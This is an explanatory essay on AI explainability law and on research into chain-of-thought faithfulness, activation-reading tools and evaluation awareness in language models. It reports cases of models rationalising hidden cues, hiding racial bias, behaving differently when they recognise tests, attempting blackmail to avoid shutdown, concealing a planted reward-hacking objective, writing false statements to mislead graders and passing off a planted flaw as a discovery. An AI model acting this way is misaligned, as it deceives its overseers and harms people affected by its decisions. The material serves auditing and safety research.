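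Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back. But they are less likely to record the model version, the full prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds, or the processing that turned the output into a decision. Suppliers also update their models. Jankov and Piernot point out that a system tested in spring may behave differently by autumn, and that without records of the changes, nobody may be able to tell which version produced a disputed result.

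Missing records are a separate problem from complexity. Even with a simple points score, a bank cannot explain last year's refusal if it has overwritten the points. But a bank that kept the exact version of an opaque model and the applicant's data could rerun the model years later and find true counterfactuals, provided the model gives the same output each time.

The SCHUFA ruling made the credit agency responsible for explaining its score, which works when one company produces a single decisive number. Article 86 instead puts the duty on the organisation using the system. That organisation can describe the system's role from its own records, but it may have to ask a supplier why the system produced a particular output. If its contract does not entitle it to an answer, it may lack the evidence it needs to meet its legal duty.

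The AI Act's postponed rules will help somewhat, because they will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and organisations generally to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months would be far too short for someone like CK, whose dispute lasted more than five years. A company that expects disputes would do better to store the model version, inputs and thresholds for as long as people can bring a claim.

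### Developers of general-purpose models

Laws on the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, focus more on safety than on decisions about individuals. The AI Act has required developers of these models to keep technical documentation since August 2025. The documentation must cover the model's architecture, number of parameters and main design choices, what the model is designed to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". Developers could easily explain the relevance of each parameter in a points score, but nobody can do this for billions of interacting parameters. The words "as applicable" presumably exempt developers from this requirement when they can't meet it.

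Developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test those models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the European Commission published a template for these incident reports in November 2025. In the template, developers report what went wrong, which is a different task from explaining the computation that caused it.

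The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signatories assess risks, evaluate their models and give regulators a report on each one. The code lists transparent chains of thought as one example of an emerging safeguard, but developers may choose others. The Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. A regulator could therefore examine a model's internal workings, although its developer has no general duty to explain them.

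California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will also require published safety plans and incident reports. Neither law requires developers to explain how a model produces its outputs.

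Developers may include evidence from a model's activations or chain of thought in these reports, and some duties may be hard to fulfil without it. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to evade control or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A developer must notice the deception to report it, and if the model's outputs look normal, it may be able to do so only if the chain of thought or activations reveal the deception.

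## Experiments on language models' explanations of themselves

A chain of thought can reveal deception only if it reflects how the model reached its output. The same condition applies when a language model explains a decision about a person. A bank needs a separate method to explain a refusal by an ordinary neural network. If it uses a language model, it can ask the model for reasons and will nearly always get a fluent reply, but it is hard to find out whether the reply is true.

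Sarkar denies that a language model's account of its own answer is an explanation, because a model asked to explain its last answer runs again and composes a new text, with no record of the computation behind the first. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe. In one example, New York lawyers submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and that legal databases contained them.

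This argument rules out one way for a model to get its own reasons right, but there are others, such as inferring them from the prompt. If a prompt contains a strong hint, a model can guess that the hint affected its answer, just as any reader could. Only experiments can show how often models' stated reasons are right.

### Adding a cue

In the standard test, researchers add a cue that changes a model's answer and then check whether the written reasoning mentions it. The test goes back to a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues (described in Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, 2026). Turpin's team gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They reordered the options in the example questions so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B on new questions, even when it was wrong, and accuracy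 fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their written reasoning gave other grounds for B and never mentioned the pattern.

In 2025 Anthropic applied a similar test to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C". Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

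For example, suppose that when given a hint, a model switches its answer to C on 400 of 1,000 questions, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 100 of those cases. The rate is 25 per cent. Questions on which the model would have chosen C anyway don't count, because the hint made no difference. Some of the 400 switches may be accidents, since models generate text partly at random. If 50 answers would have switched to C without a hint, the hint caused only about 350 switches, and the rate could be as high as 29 per cent.

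The test works because the researchers introduced one cause of the answer themselves, so they know what it is. Building a biased classifier and checking whether SHAP detects the bias solves the ground-truth problem in the same way.

### Different rates for the same model

Other studies of DeepSeek-R1 have produced very different rates. According to Barez and colleagues, James Chua and Owain Evans found that R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the same training in reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which the rate depended almost entirely on whether a hint was harmful or helpful.

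| Study | Cue | How often DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | Hints that invite the model to agree with someone | 59% |
| Anthropic | An answer placed in the prompt | About 39% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Harmful hints | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Helpful hints | Under 2% |

So no single figure describes how faithful a model's reasoning is. The last two rows may differ because a model has to discuss a misleading hint to reject it, while a helpful one fits the rest of the reasoning and goes unmentioned. If that is right, models are least likely to mention influences that look unremarkable, such as the name at the top of a job application.

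*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) warns that the rates also depend on the classifier that judges each piece of reasoning. A model might write that a note in the prompt gives the answer as C, and then derive C without referring to the note again. A lenient classifier would count this as a mention, but a strict one might require the model to state that the note affected its answer.

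*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. It may still give readers enough detail to predict the model's answer, which is one common standard for a good explanation.

The objection is fair when the stated reasoning is accurate but incomplete, but not when the model invents steps to reach the hinted answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation ending in 4, but researchers who traced its internal computation found that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value to fit. A reader could have predicted the answer from this derivation but would have been wrong about how the model reached it.

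Even if a model often mentions hints, its explanations may not be accurate, because it can mention a hint and still misdescribe everything else that affected its answer.

### Altering the written steps

Researchers can also edit a model's chain of thought and check whether its answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing steps. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model reasoned that the square root of 144 is 12 because 12 × 12 is 144. When the researchers deleted that step, the model still answered 12.

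*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes such results to show that the answer did not depend on the written steps. It attributes this to people judging chains of thought by whether the answer is right, which lets a model do well without following the steps it writes down.

A model may have used a step even if deleting it leaves the answer unchanged. Models often have several internal routes to the same answer, and when researchers block one, another can take over. For example, the model may have used the step about 12 × 12 when it was there and recalled the answer from memory when it was not. Deleting a sentence can also change the answer only because the remaining text is unlike anything the model would normally write. The editing test can therefore make a step look either less or more important than it was.

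Sometimes a model's written steps do not lead to its answer, which shows, without anyone editing the steps, that the answer came from a calculation the text does not contain. For example, when asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12, a model may write that the third side is 16, then use the correct length of 13 without comment and correctly answer 30. Following the written steps would have given 33.

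### Tasks that need written reasoning

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes from evidence like this that chains of thought often rationalise an answer instead of producing it. Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought doesn't sufficiently explain an output unless someone verifies it, and they think researchers often ignore this. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought, mostly from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and 21.7 per cent relied on the written reasoning as a true account of the model's computation. Among the medical papers, 14 out of 35 did.

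Their standard requires that each written step affect the answer, that the answer depend on the steps, and that the account include every critical cause. It does not require a transcript of every computation, since they accept, like Fleisher, that an idealised account can provide understanding. They also list sound reasoning as a necessary condition. This seems out of place because, as they admit, a faithful account of bad reasoning has to include the bad parts.

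Other researchers reply that on hard tasks the written steps are part of the computation. A language model can do only a limited amount of work per piece of text, so on a long calculation it may have to write intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with pencil and paper. Changing a result it needs would then change the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that such a chain of thought could at best serve as a log of the system's thoughts. This applies only to systems that reason in writing, because in any other system the text produced on request plays no part in how the system works.

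The reply also answers Sarkar's claim that it makes no difference whether a user asks for the answer and the explanation together or separately. The order matters because a model produces its answer from input that includes any reasons it has already written, and reasons it writes afterwards cannot have influenced that answer.

However, written reasoning steps can help a model even when their meaning does not. Barez and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which models solved problems they had previously failed after adding rows of meaningless dots, particularly with suitable training. In another study, models trained on random or corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. Better accuracy therefore does not prove that the written steps describe the model's computation. Researchers still have to test whether changing the meaning of the steps changes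 the answer.

The two sides disagree less than the title of Barez and colleagues' paper suggests. Barez and colleagues accept that a model may use the written steps to reach its answer on some complex tasks, and they recommend judging faithfulness task by task. They also support using chains of thought for monitoring, where a safety tester needs only some sign of trouble, not a complete explanation. Bowen Baker and colleagues, for example, found that written reasoning could reveal when models were earning high scores in training by cheating. A chain of thought can therefore be valuable for safety even if it would be a poor explanation to give a refused applicant.

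Barez and colleagues also consider whether they are asking more of models than of people, who rationalise too. They reply that professionals' accounts can be checked against documents, and that researchers may inspect a model's activations in ways nobody may inspect a person's mind. The second point is a good reason to expect more from developers, but it doesn't help an applicant who has only the model's written explanation.

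It is uncertain how long written reasoning will remain useful. A later model may easily do silently a task that an earlier one could do only in writing, which would remove the reason to expect its written steps to carry the computation. The comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 suggests that training in reasoning has made models mention hints more often. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its chain of thought is a less dependable guide to misbehaviour. This compares only two models, and monitorability is not the same as faithfulness, but the result is still a reason to repeat the tests on each new model.

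### Simulated hiring

Many decisions about people do not require long calculations. A language model can read a résumé and answer yes or no without writing anything else, so there is little reason to expect its decision to depend on the reasoning it writes. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether that reasoning would at least reveal discrimination.

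In one experiment, researchers changed the names on 111 real information technology résumés so that the same résumé seemed to come from a Black or White candidate, or from a man or a woman. Each prompt told the model to screen candidates for interview and included one of four instructions against bias. In simple versions of the task, these instructions led the models to treat the groups almost equally.

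Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the company was Meta and the models answered only yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates over White candidates with the same résumé by 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking for brief reasoning before the decision removed the difference, but it returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

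Across the experiments, the differences in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. They consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender effects were generally smaller. The bias was about as large after the researchers removed the language about diversity from Meta's careers page.

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning switched on, in a setting where it accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. On 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and again the reasoning never mentioned either. Some of those changes may have been accidental, since trivial details can change the decision in a borderline case. But accidental changes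 should favour each group about equally often, so they cannot account for the overall difference.

The reasons the models gave were not necessarily false. Suppose a model rejects a borderline candidate for lacking experience with cloud software, but accepts the same résumé under a name that suggests a different race. The missing experience may have counted against him, even though his apparent race changed the outcome. The model's explanation would then be incomplete rather than invented. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* draws this distinction, but it hardly matters to someone alleging discrimination, because the explanation still omits the factor he needs to know about.

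Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias by changing the models' activations. They took the difference between the average activations for inputs associated with each group as the direction in which the model represents race or gender. As the model read a résumé, they set the activations' position along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averaged 4 and the other 2, every candidate would get 3.

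The researchers tried this only on four models whose parameters are public, because it requires access to a model's internals. The remaining bias was typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The change also worked when the only sign of race in the résumé was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of artificial examples. The change lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by about 1 point or less for three of the models and by 3.7 points for the fourth.

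The experiment covered two racial groups and two genders, the prompts typically had no detailed job description, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size and direction of the bias may differ in the systems employers use now. These limits do less to weaken the finding about the reasoning, which shows that race can have a large effect on a model's decisions even when its reasoning doesn't mention race. Karvonen and Marks discovered the bias by comparing decisions on matched résumés, and needed the models' activations only to repair it.

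### Someone refused by a language model

Suppose a bank's language model refuses an applicant and writes that her savings are too low and that she missed a payment. She should check these reasons, because even a false one can expose a mistake in her record. Sarkar likewise thinks models' explanations can help users evaluate an output, as long as nobody presents them as reports of how the model works.

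For recourse, the applicant needs to know whether saving more would change the outcome. The model's own explanation is not enough evidence, but the bank can change the savings figure in her application and run the model again. Because the output may vary by chance, the bank should run both versions many times. If the model approves her in 50 per cent of runs with her present savings and 60 per cent with higher savings, the bank would need nearly 400 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A bank can easily run this test, but an applicant usually has no way to do so herself.

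If she suspects discrimination, neither she nor a regulator should take reassurance from reasoning that never mentions her race. A mention of her race would be strong grounds for a review, even though the model might have made the same decision without it. To check for an unmentioned effect, the bank or an auditor has to compare decisions on matched applications, as Karvonen and Marks did.

The bank should also keep the full prompt and the chain of thought, since the applicant may see only the final reply. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the chain of thought and the final reply can diverge in reasoning models whose parameters are public. A bank that copies the model's reply into a refusal letter cannot be sure it has given the real reasons, as the law requires.

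For a narrow decision like this one, the bank could avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to extract facts from her documents, then making the decision with a published points score. The model might still misread a document, but she could check each fact and add up the points herself.

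## Inspections of language models' internal workings

Researchers can expose a hiring model's bias by comparing its decisions on matched résumés, provided it treats the test résumés like real ones. Safety testers cannot assume this, because a language model may recognise a test and behave well only during the test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model states it.

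Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, it will misbehave in about one test in 2,000. If it recognises all of them, its results will look the same as those of a model that always behaves well, however many tests of the same kind are run. The usual bound on a model's failure rate after a run of tests without failures does not help, because it assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

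### The case for looking inside

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, makes the best-known argument that safety needs interpretability. Amodei argues that developers do not program a language model's behaviour directly, so training could produce an unintended tendency to deceive people or seek power. He compares questioning the model about this to asking people whether they are terrorists, because the answers may be informative but testers should not rely on them.

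Opacity also makes it hard to agree on how serious the danger is. Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real use, because nobody could observe deceitful reasoning inside a model as it happened. He wanted a "brain scan" that would probably detect lying, power-seeking and many other faults, and he expected researchers to have one within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

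Amodei is right that tests cannot settle how a model will act elsewhere if it recognises when it is being tested, but this does not show that a scan of its internal workings can settle it. A scan that finds no deception is reassuring only if researchers know how often the method misses deception. To measure that, they need to try the method on models whose deception they already know about.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that no current line of research, including interpretability, will give highly reliable ways to check the safety of systems far more capable than people. One of his reasons is that it is hard to prove a negative. Researchers learn something if they find a mechanism for deception, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand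 90 per cent of a model or 99.99 per cent to rule deception out.

A commenter on his post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run that part alone and discard the rest. Another replied that existing explanations describe only tiny parts of a model, and account for roughly 20 to 50 per cent of even those parts.

Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several. He thinks people came to see it as the only reliable route partly because they held behavioural tests to a standard that neither approach meets. A second layer adds more protection when it fails in different cases from the first. Two checks that each miss one deceptive model in five will together miss one in 25 if their failures are independent, but still one in five if they miss the same models.

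Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject the more ambitious project of explaining a model through its mechanisms. They argue that years of effort have failed to give insight into how AI systems behave because the field rests on a flawed assumption. There is reason to doubt that anyone can fully understand a large network, and an account short enough to read might leave out the mechanism for deception. But a tool that looks for signs of one particular problem may not need complete understanding. Their claim that the field has given no insight into behaviour is also harder to defend now than it was in 2025.

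### Turning activations into text

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method for describing activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short passages describing it. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from this description alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must contain much of the activation's information.

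Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one. If *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is what the reconstructor makes of it, the loss is

*L* = E ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its parameters to bring its output closer to *h*. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, so that descriptions from which the reconstructor did well become more likely. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

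1 − *L* / E ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. For example, if guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.50 and the trained pair's error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.70. Their models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions therefore leave out between a fifth and two fifths of the variance, and what they leave out could still matter for safety.

The loss does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by another model, and penalised later drift. The initial training alone brought the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then tested for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the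 information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. In about half of their attempts, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. This is decent evidence that the description identified something the model was using, although some of the altered couplets were garbled.

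### The Russian replies

The method's most useful result came from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They found the same pattern in transcripts that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

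The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language from very slight cues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

The diagnosis does not depend on trusting the descriptions, because the evidence for it is the faulty data, which anyone with access could inspect. A search for examples whose prompt and reply were in different languages would also have found the fault, but somebody would have had to think of running it, and that idea came from the descriptions.

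### Unspoken awareness and invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same method to look for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random points in the model's side of each transcript, and counted the transcript as aware if the description at any of these points referred to a test. Even if only one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, this rule would count about 5 per cent of transcripts as aware, so the researchers needed transcripts of real use for comparison. Among 50 transcripts of coding sessions at Anthropic, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

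It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic has chosen the main case studies for one of its audits from runs in which the model did not say it was in an evaluation, but these figures suggest that not mentioning a test is weak evidence that a model has not noticed one.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure changed as expected. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards evaluation awareness and fell when they pushed them away. When they rewrote test questions to sound like requests from real users, it fell or stayed the same. They conclude that the measure is good for comparing tests, but that a reading of 20 per cent does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of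 the time.

The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing. Sampling only fifty points in a reply thousands of words long may explain some of the misses, but even descriptions taken right beside the model's written remark about a test showed no sign of awareness. Finding no awareness is therefore weak evidence that a model has not recognised a test, which is Nanda's problem of proving a negative.

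Descriptions also often contain invented details, and further training did not make these rarer. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several points in the text. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to show whether an individual claim was true.

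All these checks concern claims about the input, which a researcher can compare with the text. Safety testers care about claims regarding what the model suspects or intends, which can't be checked this way. Buijsman answers the regress argument by saying that explanation programs are generally not opaque, but the verbaliser is as opaque as the model it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser might also add inferences of its own and attribute them to the model. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and then testing these by other means.

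The method is also expensive. Each description is about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) long, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and those of models working as agents are often longer.

### Removing the recognition of a test

A second Anthropic study went beyond reading activations and changed them, to see how a model would behave if it did not recognise a test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ of the network, the researchers calculate

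*J*ℓ = E [∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)].

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at position *t* would alter the last layer at that position or a later one, *t*′. The researchers average it over positions and 1,000 prompts so that the result, *J*ℓ, reflects the model's general tendencies rather than one context. Multiplying an activation by *J*ℓ gives its typical effect on the last layer. The model's output step then converts this effect into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a later version that sorts activations into clusters and discards those that give poor readings.

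The researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a well-known test. In the test, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and will shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens's highest-scoring words included "leverage" and "threatening", but also "fake" and "fictional".

They then chose 28 words and word fragments connected with tests and fiction, and removed the corresponding directions from the model's activations throughout the transcript. They ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times with this change and 30 times without it. The model wrote that the scenario was a test in 71 per cent of runs without the change and 3 per cent of runs with it. The unaltered model never attempted blackmail, while the altered one did in 13 of 180 runs, or about 7 per cent.

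Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the intervention had made no difference, the probability that all 13 blackmail attempts would fall among the altered runs would be less than one in 8,000, though this calculation treats the runs as independent, and they share six prompts. It is harder to rule out that the intervention caused the blackmail in some way other than by hiding the test.

The list of 28 included fragments such as "fals" and "hypoth". A model might use these directions to judge whether a claim is false or to think through what would happen if it acted, so removing them could make its reasoning worse in general. The study found that a model whose lens directions are suppressed more broadly can still write fluently but struggles with complex reasoning. Perhaps the altered model sometimes attempted blackmail because it reasoned badly, whether or not it took the situation to be real.

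The transcripts are some evidence against this. The altered model still reasoned coherently, treated the shutdown as real, and in most runs refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. If the change had simply damaged its moral reasoning, there would probably have been fewer such refusals. But slight damage could be enough to produce 13 attempts in 180 runs.

An earlier audit of the same model had a similar result. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5 at first showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. Nanda and colleagues regard this as a success for interpretability, but warn that the effect of removing awareness is difficult to separate from the intervention's side effects.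 The agreement between the two interventions is stronger evidence than either result alone, but both push the model away from the idea that the scenario is artificial, so they could have the same side effects.

Removing 28 unrelated directions of similar strength would show whether disruption alone leads to blackmail. A better test would be to leave the model unchanged and make the scenario more realistic. If blackmail became more common as signs of awareness decreased, damage to the model could not explain the increase.

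Recognising the test probably restrained Sonnet 4.5 in a minority of runs. The 7 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often the model would attempt blackmail in actual use, where such situations are rare and it might still suspect that a real one was staged.

### A model with a planted objective

Testing an inspection method properly requires a model with a hidden property that the testers already know. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained such a model in 2025, giving it a hidden objective and challenging other researchers to discover it. Amodei reports that several teams succeeded and that some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

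Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the study, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

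Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a model with odd habits. To succeed, the agent had to notice the habits and also discover that the model had learned that they exploited flaws in reward models. Agents in earlier work needed access to the training data to do this, but an agent given the new descriptions of the model's activations could succeed without it. Typically, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the activation descriptions and found the habit labelled as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders, previously the field's main tool, did not reliably help. The *Global Workspace* study reports that the Jacobian lens also detected the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to score highly with flawed reward models.

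The agent could also win without inspection. When it could search the documents from the first stage of training, it often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the descriptions added nothing. Inspection is therefore most valuable to an auditor who can read a model's activations but not its training data, though many outside auditors can read neither.

The game was also easier than a real audit because the researchers read activations from the layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature. An auditor who does not know the model's secret would not know which layer to read. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned some of the model's particular habits but never reward models.

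### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI has tried to predict a new model's misbehaviour without inspecting its internal workings. The method replays past conversations with the new model writing the replies, and counts how many of those replies are bad. The predictions differed from the observed rates by a median factor of 1.5. If the method predicts 20 bad replies in 100,000, an error of that size would put the true figure at about 13 or 30.

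Replaying conversations from real users gives the model few cues that it is being evaluated, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found few signs of evaluation awareness in ordinary use. Replay also produces an expected rate of harm, which a release decision needs and which neither the activation descriptions nor the blackmail experiment provides.

However, replay misses very rare events. If a model does something disastrous once in ten million conversations, a replay of 100,000 has only a 1 per cent chance of including an instance, but the model would still do it about 100 times in a billion conversations. Past conversations may also contain nothing like the situation that triggers the behaviour, particularly if the new model can do things its predecessors could not.

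In principle, inspection could find a dangerous tendency before anything triggers it. The *Global Workspace* study tested this on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, half of which had no test it could cheat on. At the first word of its reply, the lens ranked "fake", "secretly" and "trick" highly, but almost no such words appeared for a similar model that hadn't been trained to cheat. Replaying the harmless requests would have revealed nothing wrong. But the researchers knew what the fault was, had a clean model for comparison, and counted words from a list connected with deception. They also caution that the lens might not detect a sufficiently practised form of misbehaviour.

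### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that they had given up this goal to work on problems where they could make measurable progress. They were disappointed by the results of the ambitious approach, including their own. Most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that acted as agents and reasoned at length, the models that mattered most for safety.

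The team's experience with sparse autoencoders explains much of the change. It worked on them for much of 2024 and judged its progress largely by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a few features. Nobody knew how small the error had to be before the features were useful. The team learned more from trying practical tasks. It had expected classifiers built on these features to handle unfamiliar data better, but mostly they did not. In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, no method tried, including the autoencoders, suppressed evaluation awareness better than a direction calculated from a single pair of prompts.

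The team therefore recommends starting with the simplest method, which may be just reading the chain of thought, and testing every method on a task with a checkable answer, such as the auditing game. This is sensible, because understanding is hard to measure. The recommendation also gives reason for caution about the activation descriptions, since variance explained is another measure of reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results from the auditing game are better evidence that their method works.

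In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic of the change argued that research chosen for its foreseeable benefits rarely leads to major discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Nanda and colleagues consider the ambitious work one bet among several and think useful tools can be built without it, but they do not say that anyone should stop pursuing it.

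Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how the company's interpretability team moved away from trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, especially detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, though it still does some basic research.

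Lindsey argues mainly that inspecting models' internal workings is urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less dependable for monitoring than its predecessor's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was responding to when it acted, and they may not be able to learn this from its written account.

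Both laboratories still inspect models, but they now expect less from inspection than Amodei's brain scan. A tool can help an investigator find the cause of a known fault even if it cannot show that the model has no others. It can also be useful without giving a good mechanistic explanation. A list of words from the Jacobian lens can help a tester decide where to look, although it would do badly by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standards because it traces no causal chain through the network.

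### Inspection in release decisions

Anthropic has used these tools in its pre-release audits of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Much of their contribution was to explain behaviour that auditors could already see. In one transcript, Mythos Preview was told not to use a type of shortcut called a macro. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Anyone who read the program could see the false statement, and descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was meant to mislead whoever graded the work.

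Auditors would have had good reason to worry about the false statement even without knowing its cause. The same is true of an Opus 4.6 session in which the model failed to find a flaw in some software, planted one, and presented it as a discovery. The cause can still matter, because a careless mistake and an attempt to deceive call for different remedies.

Evaluation awareness is the strongest evidence that inspection was necessary. Sonnet 4.5's perfect score did not show how far it depended on the model recognising the tests. The model often wrote that it was being tested, so anyone who read its reasoning had grounds to doubt the score. Inspection added an estimate of how the model would behave if it did not recognise the tests, though possible side effects made that estimate uncertain. In seven of Opus 4.6's evaluations, the written reasoning gave no warning, so auditors would have needed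 the activations or some other indirect test. One such test is to ask the model afterwards whether it had been in an evaluation, though a deceptive model might lie.

So far, inspection has mostly been an additional check. It has helped investigators find causes they might have missed and shown that some test results deserved less trust. Investigators still needed other evidence to confirm what inspection suggested, and testers could have obtained much of that evidence without inspecting the model.

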